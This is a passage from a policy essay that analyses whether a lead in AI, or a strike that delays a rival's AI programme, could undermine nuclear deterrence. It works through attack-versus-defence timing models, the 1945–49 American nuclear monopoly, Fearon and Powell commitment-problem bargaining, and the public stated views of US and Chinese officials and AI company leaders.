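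To go further, the attacker would have to disarm the target. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed with him, describe three ways to do so, and AI could help with each. The attacker could destroy all the target's nuclear weapons, cut the communications it needs to launch them, or shoot down whatever it launches.

| Task | How AI might help | What stands in the way |
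|---|---|---|
| Find every submarine | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data to pick out faint traces | Seawater blocks radar, submarines are very quiet, and underwater loudspeakers can imitate them |
| Find every mobile launcher | Search satellite images and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can | Launchers can drive faster, hide under netting and mix with decoys |
| Cut off launch orders | Hack command networks | Networks overlap, some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed orders for use if Britain falls |
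| Shoot down surviving missiles | Predict flight paths and tell warheads from decoys | Decoys cost less than interceptors, and a state can also deliver bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them in |

Many of these countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI. The attacker has to succeed against nearly every target at once, because a single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If it must destroy 100 targets and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, it destroys all of them only about 37% of the time. Even with a 99.9% chance for each, it misses at least one about 10% of the time.

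The attacker also couldn't rehearse, and Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate an operation's chance of success when it has thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic test. Hacking has the same problem, because a trial run against a rival's nuclear command network could look like the start of a war. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be computationally intractable for any machine, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

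How much retaliation a government would accept is a political question. Many academics hold that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves nothing useful, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has instead long followed damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who thinks this way might feel able to coerce a rival well before a perfect first strike is possible.

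Fearon makes a strong case about the kinds of attack experts can already describe. His case is less conclusive about inventions nobody has thought of, and he admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. But as he says, if we assume AI can do anything physics allows, no policy can protect against it and there is little left to discuss.

### Whether cheap engineering could defeat a deterrent

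Pimpale (2026) gives the most concrete reply in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins any spending contest. If AI lets the leader build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader wins instead.

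Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford several huge projects at once. Satellites would look for submarines, using radar to detect their wakes and lasers to detect the submarines themselves at depths of up to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors would be stationed in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the moral barrier to launching one.

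The tenfold saving is less well supported than the rest of the argument. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration takes 21% to 22%. Even if AI did all this work for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and purchased components. Pimpale expects large savings there too, since much of a component's price reflects earlier engineering work. He
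 also expects larger savings on military products than on commercial ones.

When a rival is delayed, how fast costs fall matters more than how far they fall. Suppose AI reduces costs tenfold at a steady rate over five years. A target six months behind pays what the attacker paid six months earlier, only about 26% more. If interceptors used to cost ten times as much as missiles, the attacker's interceptors would still cost about eight times as much as the target's missiles. The attacker would gain the full tenfold advantage only if the whole reduction came within six months. Pimpale's argument therefore supports the claim that a large and lasting AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence, but gives much less support to the claim that a short delay could.

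### Attack time, defence time and lag

Whether a lead lets the attacker disarm its rival depends partly on speed. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage arrives first, the threatened state is vulnerable until it adapts.

Three quantities make this comparison exact. The attack time, A, is how long the leader needs to prepare a disarming attack once its AI is good enough to begin. The defence time, D, is how long the follower needs to prepare a defence that would defeat this attack, once its own AI has reached the same level. The lag, L, is how many months later the follower reaches that level. The attack is ready at month A and the defence at month L + D, so the leader can disarm the follower if:

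A < L + D

If A is shorter than L, the leader can attack before the follower has begun to prepare. If A is shorter than D, a lead of one day is enough, so neither side was safe even when they were level. The length of a delay matters most when defence is faster than attack, because a long enough lag can cancel the defender's advantage.

The table gives illustrative cases in months. The first two rows differ only in the six-month lag, and so do the next two.

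| Case | A | D | L | Attack ready | Defence ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack mostly through software, no lag | 9 | 5 | 0 | Month 9 | Month 5 |
| The same attack, six-month lag | 9 | 5 | 6 | Month 9 | Month 11 |
| Attack that needs new satellites, drones and interceptors, no lag | 36 | 12 | 0 | Month 36 | Month 12 |
| The same attack, six-month lag | 36 | 12 | 6 | Month 36 | Month 18 |
| The same attack, six-month lag, all preparations five times as fast | 7.2 | 2.4 | 6 | Month 7.2 | Month 8.4 |

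In the software case, the six-month lag means the target finishes its defence two months after the attack instead of four months before it. If the attacker has to build large amounts of hardware, the target still finishes 18 months before the attack, despite the same lag.

The last row shows how faster progress can make a short lag dangerous. If AI speeds up attack and defence equally, by a factor of k, while the lag stays at L months, the condition becomes A − D < k × L. A six-month lag is then equivalent to a 6k-month lag at the old pace. In the hardware case, A − D is 24 months, so a six-month lag becomes decisive once attack and defence are both more than four times as fast.

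#### What AI could shorten

AI would probably speed up some tasks more than others. It could quickly improve how a state analyzes the data it already collects, and it could find flaws in software. It would do less to speed up building and launching satellites. Training forces, rewriting military plans and persuading a president to trust the result could take longer still. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's report that it had located all of China's nuclear weapons.

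The attacks that take the least time to prepare may also be the hardest to notice. Other states would see a new network of ocean sensors or orbiting interceptors and have years to respond, but they might not notice that a rival had become much better at interpreting its existing satellite images. Software attacks are therefore the most plausible way for a lag of months to become decisive, though software alone would leave the target's weapons intact. Fearon expects a cyberattack on nuclear command systems to work only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the target recovered.

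AI could also shorten the defence time by finding and repairing the same flaws. It could shorten the lag too, if the target used it to copy or steal the attacker's advances.

#### Defences that need no advanced AI

The formula assumes that the follower can't start its defence until its AI catches up. But a state can start building netting, decoys and extra launchers, and separating its command systems more strictly from the internet, as soon as it feels threatened. When it can start these defences therefore depends on when the warning comes rather than on the lag in AI.

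A strike that slows the target's AI programme could speed up its nuclear defences, because the strike is also a clear warning. The target's government would have strong reason to disperse its launchers and build decoys, and damage to its data centres would not prevent this. In the software case above, suppose five months of this low-tech work would be enough. If the target began by month 2, it would finish by month 7, two months before the attack was ready.

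These defences have their own dangers. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let lower-ranking officers decide to fire. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states that are less confident in their second-strike forces are more likely to integrate AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. A target could therefore keep its deterrent and still face a higher risk of nuclear war.

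### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The premise has one close historical test, the US nuclear monopoly. The United States exploded its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. Only one superpower had this revolutionary weapon for 49 months, about eight times as long as a six-month delay.

Some people wanted to use the opportunity to wage a preventive nuclear war. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported the idea and that the mathematician John von Neumann prominently advocated it. The historian Gentile writes that it became widespread among American planners after 1945. The United States also tried to prevent a Soviet bomb peacefully through the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic technology under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

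The monopoly ended without lock-in, and historians and strategists give several reasons. One is that the United States was less powerful than the monopoly suggests. It had few bombs and struggled to work out how to deliver them. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, notes that in May 1949, 46 months into the 49-month lag, a committee set up by the American military chiefs reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

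This reason applies only partly to AI. Any satellites, drones or interceptors needed for an attack would take time to build, as bombs and bombers did. But a state can copy software as soon as it works, and AI could speed up production, which the first atomic bombs could not do.

American leaders were also unwilling to attack. Winter-Levy says they thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear strike, and they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Gentile adds that striking first went against a powerful American ideal, so even officials who favoured it were often cryptic about their support. These inhibitions should still apply to a nuclear first strike, but they would probably be weaker for a cyberattack that disabled a rival's forces without killing many people. They may also be weaker in a government that has already carried out a slowing strike, since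 it has shown it will attack first for some purposes.

The Soviet Union kept working on a bomb during the American monopoly. According to Military History Online, the monopoly did not make Soviet nuclear ambitions technically infeasible. Soviet spies also helped the country copy the American design. AI could spread in the same way. But atomic bombs did not help the Americans design better bombs faster, so their lead did not compound. If an AI lead does compound, the leader's breakthrough may no longer matter by the time a follower reproduces it four years later.

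China or the United States would also be harder to attack today than the Soviet Union was in 1945. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons then, whereas both countries have them now, so an attacker would have to overcome an existing deterrent.

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a state can hold a large lead in an immensely powerful weapon for years without gaining the ability to disarm its rival or stop it from catching up. But a single case can't show that a monopoly never leads to domination. Different American leaders might have chosen war, and a longer monopoly might have produced enough bombs to win one.

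### When the delay itself tips the balance

We can now separate the effect of a delay from the effect of a lead that already existed. Suppose the attacker is L₀ months ahead before the strike, and the strike adds d months. The delay changes the outcome only if:

L₀ + D ≤ A < L₀ + D + d

Without the strike, the target would have finished its defence in time, but with less than d months to spare. If the delay is six months, the attack must come within six months after that original finish date.

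In the hardware case, the attack time is 36 months and the defence time is 12. An attacker with a 30-month lead can disarm the target without sabotage, because the defence would not be ready until month 42. With a 20-month lead, a strike that delays the target by six months is decisive, because it moves the defence from month 32 to month 38, after the attack is ready. With a seven-month lead, roughly the average American lead over China since 2023, the same strike delays the defence only from month 19 to month 25, so the target remains safe.

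A gap of about a year is therefore decisive only if the attack is quick to prepare or AI has greatly sped up the preparation of both attack and defence. The target must also have failed to protect itself by simpler means, and the attacker must trust an untested plan enough to risk nuclear retaliation. These conditions could all hold during a very fast intelligence explosion, but they are unlikely to hold at the pace of AI progress seen so far, when most of the important military steps still depend on factories, tests and human decisions.

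Smaller differences could still matter for coercion. A target that believed it had lost some of its deterrent might yield in a dispute it would previously have been willing to fight over, and six months could be enough to settle it.

Even an attacker able to disarm the target would have to do so before the target's defences were ready, or it would lose that ability. It might remain years ahead in AI, but it would again face a rival able to destroy its cities. Permanent dominance would therefore require a second decision after the strike that slowed the target's AI programme, either to disarm the target or to shut down the programme for good.

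## Why a promise to stop at delay is hard to believe

An attacker could promise to slow its rival by six months and go no further. The target has to judge whether the attacker will keep that promise once it is further ahead. No court or police force can make a state keep its word, so a bargain may fail because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

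The idea comes from a general puzzle about why states fight. War is costly, so some settlement should always exist that both sides prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of a state with an 80% chance of winning. Both sides would do better if the weaker state handed over about 80% of the expected spoils without a war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) offers two main reasons why sensible governments fight anyway. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and so never find the settlement, or they may find it but be unable to trust each other to keep it. The second problem can cause a war even if neither side has deceived the other.

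### A bargain both sides want but cannot keep

Suppose a slowing strike has just succeeded, and the target is deciding whether to go to war before the attacker's lead grows. Everything the two states could divide, such as territory, trade and influence, is worth 100, with 20 of that now and 80 in the future. The winner of a war takes everything, but fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10.

If the target fights now, it has a 50% chance of winning, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each side. Both would prefer an even split without a war, which would give each of them 50.

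Most of what is being divided, however, lies in the future, when the attacker will be stronger. Suppose the target's chance of winning will by then be only 10%. A war over the future would be worth 0.1 × 80 − 10 = −2 to the target, so it would accept nothing rather than fight, and the attacker could offer it nothing. The attacker can hand over all of the present, but that is worth only 20. Fighting now is worth 40 to the target, so it goes to war.

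Now suppose the target's later chance of winning will be 40%. A later war would be worth 0.4 × 80 − 10 = 22 to the target, so the attacker would have to offer it at least 22 to avoid one. If the target also receives all of the present, peace is worth 20 + 22 = 42 to it, which is slightly better than war now. The two are worth the same if the target's later chance is 37.5%.

In the 10% case, the attacker strongly prefers peace, because it could give up everything in the present and still keep the 80 that comes later, twice what it would get from a war. It would gladly promise the target a share of that 80, but the target knows the attacker will have no reason to hand it over when the time comes.

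This calculation assumes that the attacker will later drive the hardest possible bargain. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that war can follow even if the rising state promises as much as it credibly can, which is everything except what it could secure by fighting. In the 10% case, a later war would be worth 0.9 × 80 − 10 = 62 to the attacker, so it can credibly promise the target at most 80 − 62 = 18. Adding the 20 from the present brings the target's total to 38, which is still less than 40.

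| Target's later chance of winning | What the target can expect later | Value of peace, including all of the present | Result, if war now is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 to 18 | 20 to 38 | War |
| 25% | 10 to 30 | 30 to 50 | Depends on how hard the attacker bargains later |
| 40% | 22 to 42 | 42 to 62 | Peace |

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down if the rising state's payoff from fighting will increase by more than the two sides save by not fighting now. In the 10% case, the attacker's payoff from fighting rises by 22, from 40 to 62, while peace saves only 20, the sum of the two sides' war costs.

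The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the target's chance of winning falls first to 40%, and then to 10% only when half of the future has passed. The attacker can give the target 18 now and 22 during the first half of the future, which together match the 40 the target could get from war. The target's chance of winning still ends up at 10%, but at each stage the attacker can offer the target enough to prevent a war.

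### Why sincerity does not solve the problem

These calculations do not depend on what the attacker meant to achieve by its strike. In Fearon's account, each state understands the other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change. The declining state goes to war, even if it expects no invasion, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger.

Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not push too hard in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia could have gained more there and would have been tempted to try, whether or not it wanted to conquer anyone. Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made Germany's leaders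 more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

Even an attacker that sincerely wanted only a six-month delay would still have ordinary disputes with the target some years later, over trade, technology or territory. It would settle them on better terms than before.

The argument assumes that states take roughly what their strength allows. If the target could be certain that the attacker would never use its advantage, it could believe the promise however far power shifted. But it would have to be certain about the attacker's future governments as well as the present one.

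A more destructive war also changes the result. If each side lost 30 by fighting instead of 10, fighting now would be worth only 20 to the target, and the attacker could offer that much in the present alone. No later shift of power, however large, would then make war the better choice for the target. A war between nuclear powers could easily be that destructive. The attacker's promise would be no more believable, but the target would have no better option than to live with the risk.

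Nuclear weapons may also limit how far power shifts. Fearon argues, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, that AGI would give a rival little leverage over a nuclear-armed state. If he is right, the target would keep a strong bargaining position on the issues it cares about most, and the commitment problem he described in 1995 would be fairly mild between the United States and China. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* takes the opposite view and puts the chance that a country alone in developing superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%. How serious the commitment problem is therefore depends on the argument's disputed fourth premise, that a lead becomes power over the rival.

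### How a slowing strike creates its own commitment problem

The two states in the example may have had no commitment problem before the strike, which lowers the target's later chance of winning. If the target expected a 50% chance of winning both now and later, later bargaining would be worth at least 30 to it. If it also received everything at stake in the present, peace would be worth at least 50, more than the 40 it could get from war.

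A slowing strike more closely resembles a dispute over something that is itself a source of power than the situation in many accounts of preventive war, where one country's economy or army grows faster than another's. In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently because he thought the Soviet Union needed them to defend Leningrad. Fearon says the Finns refused largely because they did not trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Stalin's stated need may have been genuine, but the islands would still have strengthened him in the next dispute.

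If AI progress compounds, a target that accepts a six-month delay loses six months of progress and also some of its strength in every later negotiation. A more successful strike shifts more power, which makes the attacker's promise to stop at delay less believable. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, describes a related "assurance dilemma": the steps a state takes to make its threats severe and believable also make it harder for the other side to believe that it will hold back if they comply.

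A mild strike may avoid war without solving this problem. Powell discusses a model in which one state makes a series of demands, each of which slightly improves its position for the next. If no single concession changes the balance sharply, the other state never has quite enough reason to fight and keeps giving way. Similarly, a series of short delays could leave the target very weak even if each was too small to justify a war. A target that foresaw this might resist the first strike more strongly than six months of lost progress would seem to justify.

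Stopping at delay may also be expensive for the attacker. If the target rebuilds, the danger that prompted the strike will eventually return, and the attacker would have to strike again or keep paying to deter it. Powell shows that a state may prefer to try to eliminate a threat permanently if holding it off forever would cost more. President Dwight Eisenhower considered this reasoning in a 1953 letter, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He worried that the cost of maintaining a deterrent indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. He did not start that war, but his letter shows that a government that begins with a limited aim can still feel pressure to seek a permanent solution.

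#### Whether the threat of war could prevent the shift

One reason for hope is that a slowing strike, unlike ordinary economic growth, happens only if somebody chooses it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) points out that most large, rapid shifts of power come from deliberate military investments. In its model, if a rival can see the investment decision perfectly, peace prevails because the threat of preventive war deters the investment. If the rival cannot see it, a state may be tempted to build up in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Knowing this, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

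This suggests that an open strike on data centres should be easier to deter than hidden sabotage. But deterrence has to work before the strike. Afterwards, the shift in power depends on how fast the attacker's own AI programme advances, and much of that work is hard to see from outside.

The attacker could still stop the shift by limiting its own progress. Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because this may save it from attack. European powers once did something similar when a state that gained territory allowed its rivals compensating gains. After a strike that slows its target, the attacker could likewise pause its own programme for as long as the target's was delayed, or share enough of its advances to close the gap. In the example, raising the target's later chance of winning from 10% to 37.5% would be enough, even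 though that is short of full equality.

A matching pause by the attacker is more convincing than a promise because it reduces the power the target fears. The attacker would still have to prove that it had stopped, and it might restart early.

### Why large costs may not bind a dominant state

States often try to make a promise believable by arranging to lose something if they break it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could do this for a promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They identify two difficulties, which would apply equally to an attacker's promise to stop at delay.

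The "power shift problem" is that a promise made now has to constrain a much stronger state later. In the 10% case, the target will choose peace only if it gets at least 20 from the future, on top of all of the present. But the attacker would later gain 20 by refusing to hand over that share, so only a penalty of at least 20, as much as everything at stake in the present, would make it keep its promise. If AI also produces enormous economic growth, a sum that looks very large today may seem trivial by then.

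The most familiar penalty for breaking a promise is a damaged reputation. A government can make a promise publicly so that voters and other countries will punish it for going back on its word. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Countries usually punish one another by withholding future cooperation, which a dominant state might no longer need. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a country might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but probably not enough to make the promise credible by itself.

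Spending a large sum in advance also does little to make the promise believable. An aggressive state would pay as much as a restrained one to avoid a preventive war, and has even more reason to, because it hopes to exploit its advantage later. The money would also be gone by the time the state chose whether to keep its promise, so it would not affect that choice.

Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, writes that a state can reassure its rivals by remaining vulnerable to punishment, but only if they believe they could punish it severely enough. A slowing strike weakens one of the target's possible means of punishment, since a damaged AI programme is less able to retaliate in kind or compete for allies. The target would still have its nuclear weapons, which is another reason their survival matters so much. Mueller also warns that reputations change slowly and that actions outweigh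 words when the two conflict. An attacker would therefore find it hard to offer convincing reassurance just after a strike.

The "type shift problem" is that the attacker's intentions can change. A state's "type" is how much it would want to exploit its advantage, and this can shift when new leaders take office or existing ones change their minds. Patell and Guest add that dominance itself might make leaders more aggressive, and that past behaviour is a poor guide because no official has ever held so much power.

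They derive a simple threshold. Suppose the target believes that the attacker's present leaders are restrained, but there is a probability *p* that the attacker will have become aggressive by the time it is dominant. Let *c* be what a preventive war would cost the target, and *V* what it would lose if the attacker exploited its dominance. The target will refrain from war only if:

p ≤ c / V

The target can tolerate at most a 10% chance that the attacker turns aggressive if domination would be ten times as bad as war, and at most a 50% chance if it would be twice as bad. Under this formula, even a sincere promise fails if the target thinks the next government is too likely to abandon it. Leaders can also become friendlier. Mueller expects leadership changes in both the United States and China, probably before AGI arrives, and warns against assuming that their present hostility will last.

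### When a weaker promise is enough

The hardest case is a target that feels sure the attacker will become dominant and will use its dominance to destroy the target's independence. Patell and Guest concede that reassurance would probably fail there without major technical breakthroughs. But they consider that case much more demanding than what is likely to happen, because a real government would be unsure of three things:

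- whether AI can give any state a decisive strategic advantage;
- whether this particular rival is on course to get one;
- whether the rival would want to use it to threaten other countries' survival.

The target needs much less reassurance when it is uncertain about each of these. With the same 10% threshold for war, a government that gives each of the three a 30% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, faces a danger of about 3%, so it has no reason to go to war even without a promise. If it gives each a 60% chance, the danger is about 22%. To bring the danger down to the threshold, the attacker would then have to persuade it to lower the third figure from 60% to about 28%, which is far easier than persuading it that the danger is zero.

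*Peaceful Uncertainty* supports this argument with a formal model. Standard models of the commitment problem assume that states know how power will shift. If states instead have to estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, commitment problems can still cause war, but less often than the standard models predict. This uncertainty seems especially relevant to AI, since even specialists disagree about how large the present gap is and whether it will grow.

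However, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that uncertainty can also be dangerous, because rivals who cannot see each other's AI capabilities may find it harder to agree on terms, which is the other main cause of war in Fearon's account. A strike that set the target back six months would probably also make it think the attacker was more likely to get ahead and less likely to have good intentions. Patell and Guest mainly consider a state that gains its lead by building AI faster, so their relatively hopeful conclusion applies less well to one that has just sabotaged a rival.

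They also argue that the attacker's promise has to hold only until the target catches up, which makes the type shift problem much smaller when the advantage is temporary. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that the attacker's leadership turns aggressive. The total risk is about 6% if the target needs two years to catch up but 26% if it needs ten, so a target willing to accept a 10% risk could rely on the promise in the first case but not in the second. Anything that helps the target catch up, such as copying or access to chips, therefore also makes the promise easier to believe.

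A state that will soon lose an advantage has a reason to use it first. As the target recovers, the attacker loses relative power, and it may doubt the target's promises not to take revenge. A promise to delay a rival by only two years would therefore be hardest to keep near the end of those two years. Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war over AGI unlikely, but think a state is more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one.

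Stronger guarantees might cover that period. The attacker could keep some of its AI chips in a country that could seize them, build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or have important military systems automatically disabled after a first strike. Patell and Guest consider all of these speculative. The attacker would also need them working before its lead became decisive, which leaves little time if the strike to slow its rival comes late in the race.

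## What governments believe and how likely they are to strike

A government can believe that AI is vital to national power without believing that a six-month delay would be decisive. It may also expect someone to win the AI race but think the loser could recover. Leaders will see a short delay as fatal only if they think that AI leads compound and that a compounding lead becomes power over the rival. Public statements rarely separate these beliefs, so readers can easily infer too much from them.

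### American officials

American officials believe there is an AI race. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and has said it seeks "global AI dominance". Rendall and colleagues note that the administration also cites the risk of losing ground to competitors when it argues against regulation. But these statements don't explain why a lead would last, and a president who expected only ordinary commercial and military benefits from better AI could use the same slogans.

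Governments' actions are probably a better guide to their beliefs than their slogans. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. A government would presumably want such measures if it thought a few months could settle its future. The American chip curbs of November 2026 are a step toward them, though a government might impose such curbs just to protect an ordinary lead.

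Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior American national security figures for *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. None of them was confident that they could predict how AI would affect security. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap."

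OpenAI has an interest in officials taking AI seriously, but gains little by reporting that they are unsure. The interviews are also fairly old for this subject. The paper appeared nine months before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and some of those officials may have changed their minds since.

The CNAS report that recommended an exercise on stopping Chinese AGI is evidence of analysts' views, not the government's. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. According to *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, he said in September that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify action to stop Chinese AGI. He worried that China might make a sudden breakthrough, perhaps in robotics. But *Un ancien responsable de l'administration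 Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* reports that he called military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. CNAS also does not assume that AGI would automatically bring dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail.

### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies come much closer to stating the argument. Amodei's 2025 remark that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage roughly states its first two premises. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that progress would obviously be very different if AI could do a decade's research in a year or a month. Hendrycks and Khoja quote both men and say that most of the leading companies are planning for fully automated AI research. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and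 slow geopolitical rivals". A foreign government could reasonably notice the aim of slowing rivals, though nothing in the phrase implies sabotage.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as summarised in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and suggests that China could use such a lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

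The 2025 statement describes a lead as something that might grow, while the 2026 statement describes it as a number of months that a careful country can use up on safety. Both can be true, because a lag that stays constant in months can still widen as a ratio. But someone who took the 2025 statement very seriously would be reluctant to use up many of those months.

Bauschard objects that the essay never explains how a small advantage in models would become military domination. China might have better factories and robots while the United States has the better model, and a lead might vanish with the next release. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to most of what company leaders say about China. They give reasons to expect fast progress and then largely assume that political power will follow.

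They also have commercial reasons to talk this way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues that people associated with the United States constructed almost the entire story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues cite his view that companies use this story to attract resources and resist regulation. Rendall and colleagues think some of its promoters are sincere and others may be exaggerating the threat.

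A rival government has to decide which claims about AI to believe, and caution might lead it to believe too many. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no state can base its security on the hope that the leading companies are wrong about automated research.

### Chinese officials and developers

In public, China talks about AI mainly as something to use. A May 2026 report from JPMorganChase's geopolitics centre contrasts an American bet on the most capable models with a Chinese bet on adoption, scale and building AI into physical systems. Mazarr reads the reporting on official Chinese views similarly. Chinese experts, he writes, see a gradual competition and no approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage. He thinks neither government has so far treated AI as a contest it might suddenly lose. Rendall and colleagues likewise think China is not yet determined to race to superintelligence,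 though CNAS sees AGI gaining importance in Beijing.

Chinese officials have heard the technical half of the argument, that AI could improve itself, from one of their own developers. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, spoke to policymakers and investors at the Zhongguancun Forum, China's premier state-backed technology event. She predicted that no AI trend of the coming year would matter more than "self-evolution", and said developers had begun to see a practical path to it (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). It is unclear whether the officials drew any conclusion about permanent dominance.

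Chinese reactions to the CNAS report also suggest some skepticism about the idea. *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Chinese news and commentary site 观察者网, relayed criticism that the report used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. 华侨网 restated China's position that people must control military AI and that states should not turn technology into a weapon. These are commentaries, and a writer who privately thought AGI was close would still have good reason to call an American proposal to bomb China reckless.

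Delaney points out that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could be slow to recognise the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones. That is a sensible assumption for an American planner, but it is weak evidence of what China's leaders believe.

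Public evidence suggests that the belief is strongest among people who run American AI companies and among some analysts. American and Chinese officials seem less convinced, though the evidence is much thinner for China, where secret planning could differ greatly from public policy.

### Which beliefs make an attack more likely

RAND's research on preventive attack treats such beliefs as a cause of war in their own right. Burdette and Demelash set out the framework in May 2025, and RAND later published a fuller version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists its four variables:

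- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
- how well the available ways of preventing it would work;
- what they would cost;
- how far leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including conflict in the form of excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last. Leaders with nearly the same beliefs would see a short delay as permanent subordination. Those who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and the armed forces have less reason to attack, because they can hope to catch up. Recursive self-improvement would leave a follower much less hope of catching up if it changed the military balance before the follower could react.

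Doubts about AI on the battlefield also reduce the pressure to strike. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily, because war is competitive and opponents adapt. According to the paper, preventive conflict over AGI is unlikely if policymakers share this view.

The second variable depends partly on how countries build their data centres. The RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not rest on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller also favour a more resilient AI industry, whatever path the technology takes. MAIM's defenders are warier, because a rival could see drastic hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance. A government also has a reason to strike sooner if it expects its rival's data centres to be much safer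 in two years.

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so the likely damage is a strong reason for them to avoid war with each other. The study still describes a case in which leaders might choose war. They would have to believe that AGI was about to leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent this without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway.

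Of the variables, the fourth is the easiest for a government to make worse through what it says. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that describing AI development as a race makes practical cooperation look like conceding an advantage, which makes trust harder to rebuild. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that even if AI could never transform the balance of power, adversaries who thought American AI was about to do so would be more likely to take extreme action.

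RAND's analysis of three scenarios puts the probability of war low in absolute terms, but considers an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI relatively more likely than one to prevent it. Lawfare describes a similar temptation for a country that alone has AGI to attack before its rivals can get it. RAND's finding is a problem for MAIM's defenders, who mostly have in mind a trailing state striking to pull back a leader, whereas a strike by the leader would widen the gap.

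Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become could make preventive attacks more likely, but keeping leaders uninformed would be hard to defend and would probably fail once the effects of AI became obvious.

### If a trailing state can see the lead compounding

The case for expecting an attack is strongest if AI determines military and economic power, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, and rivals can see this happening. A trailing state then knows that its position will worsen each year. If it expects to lose everything eventually, it has a reason to attack while it still can, even if that means a terrible war.

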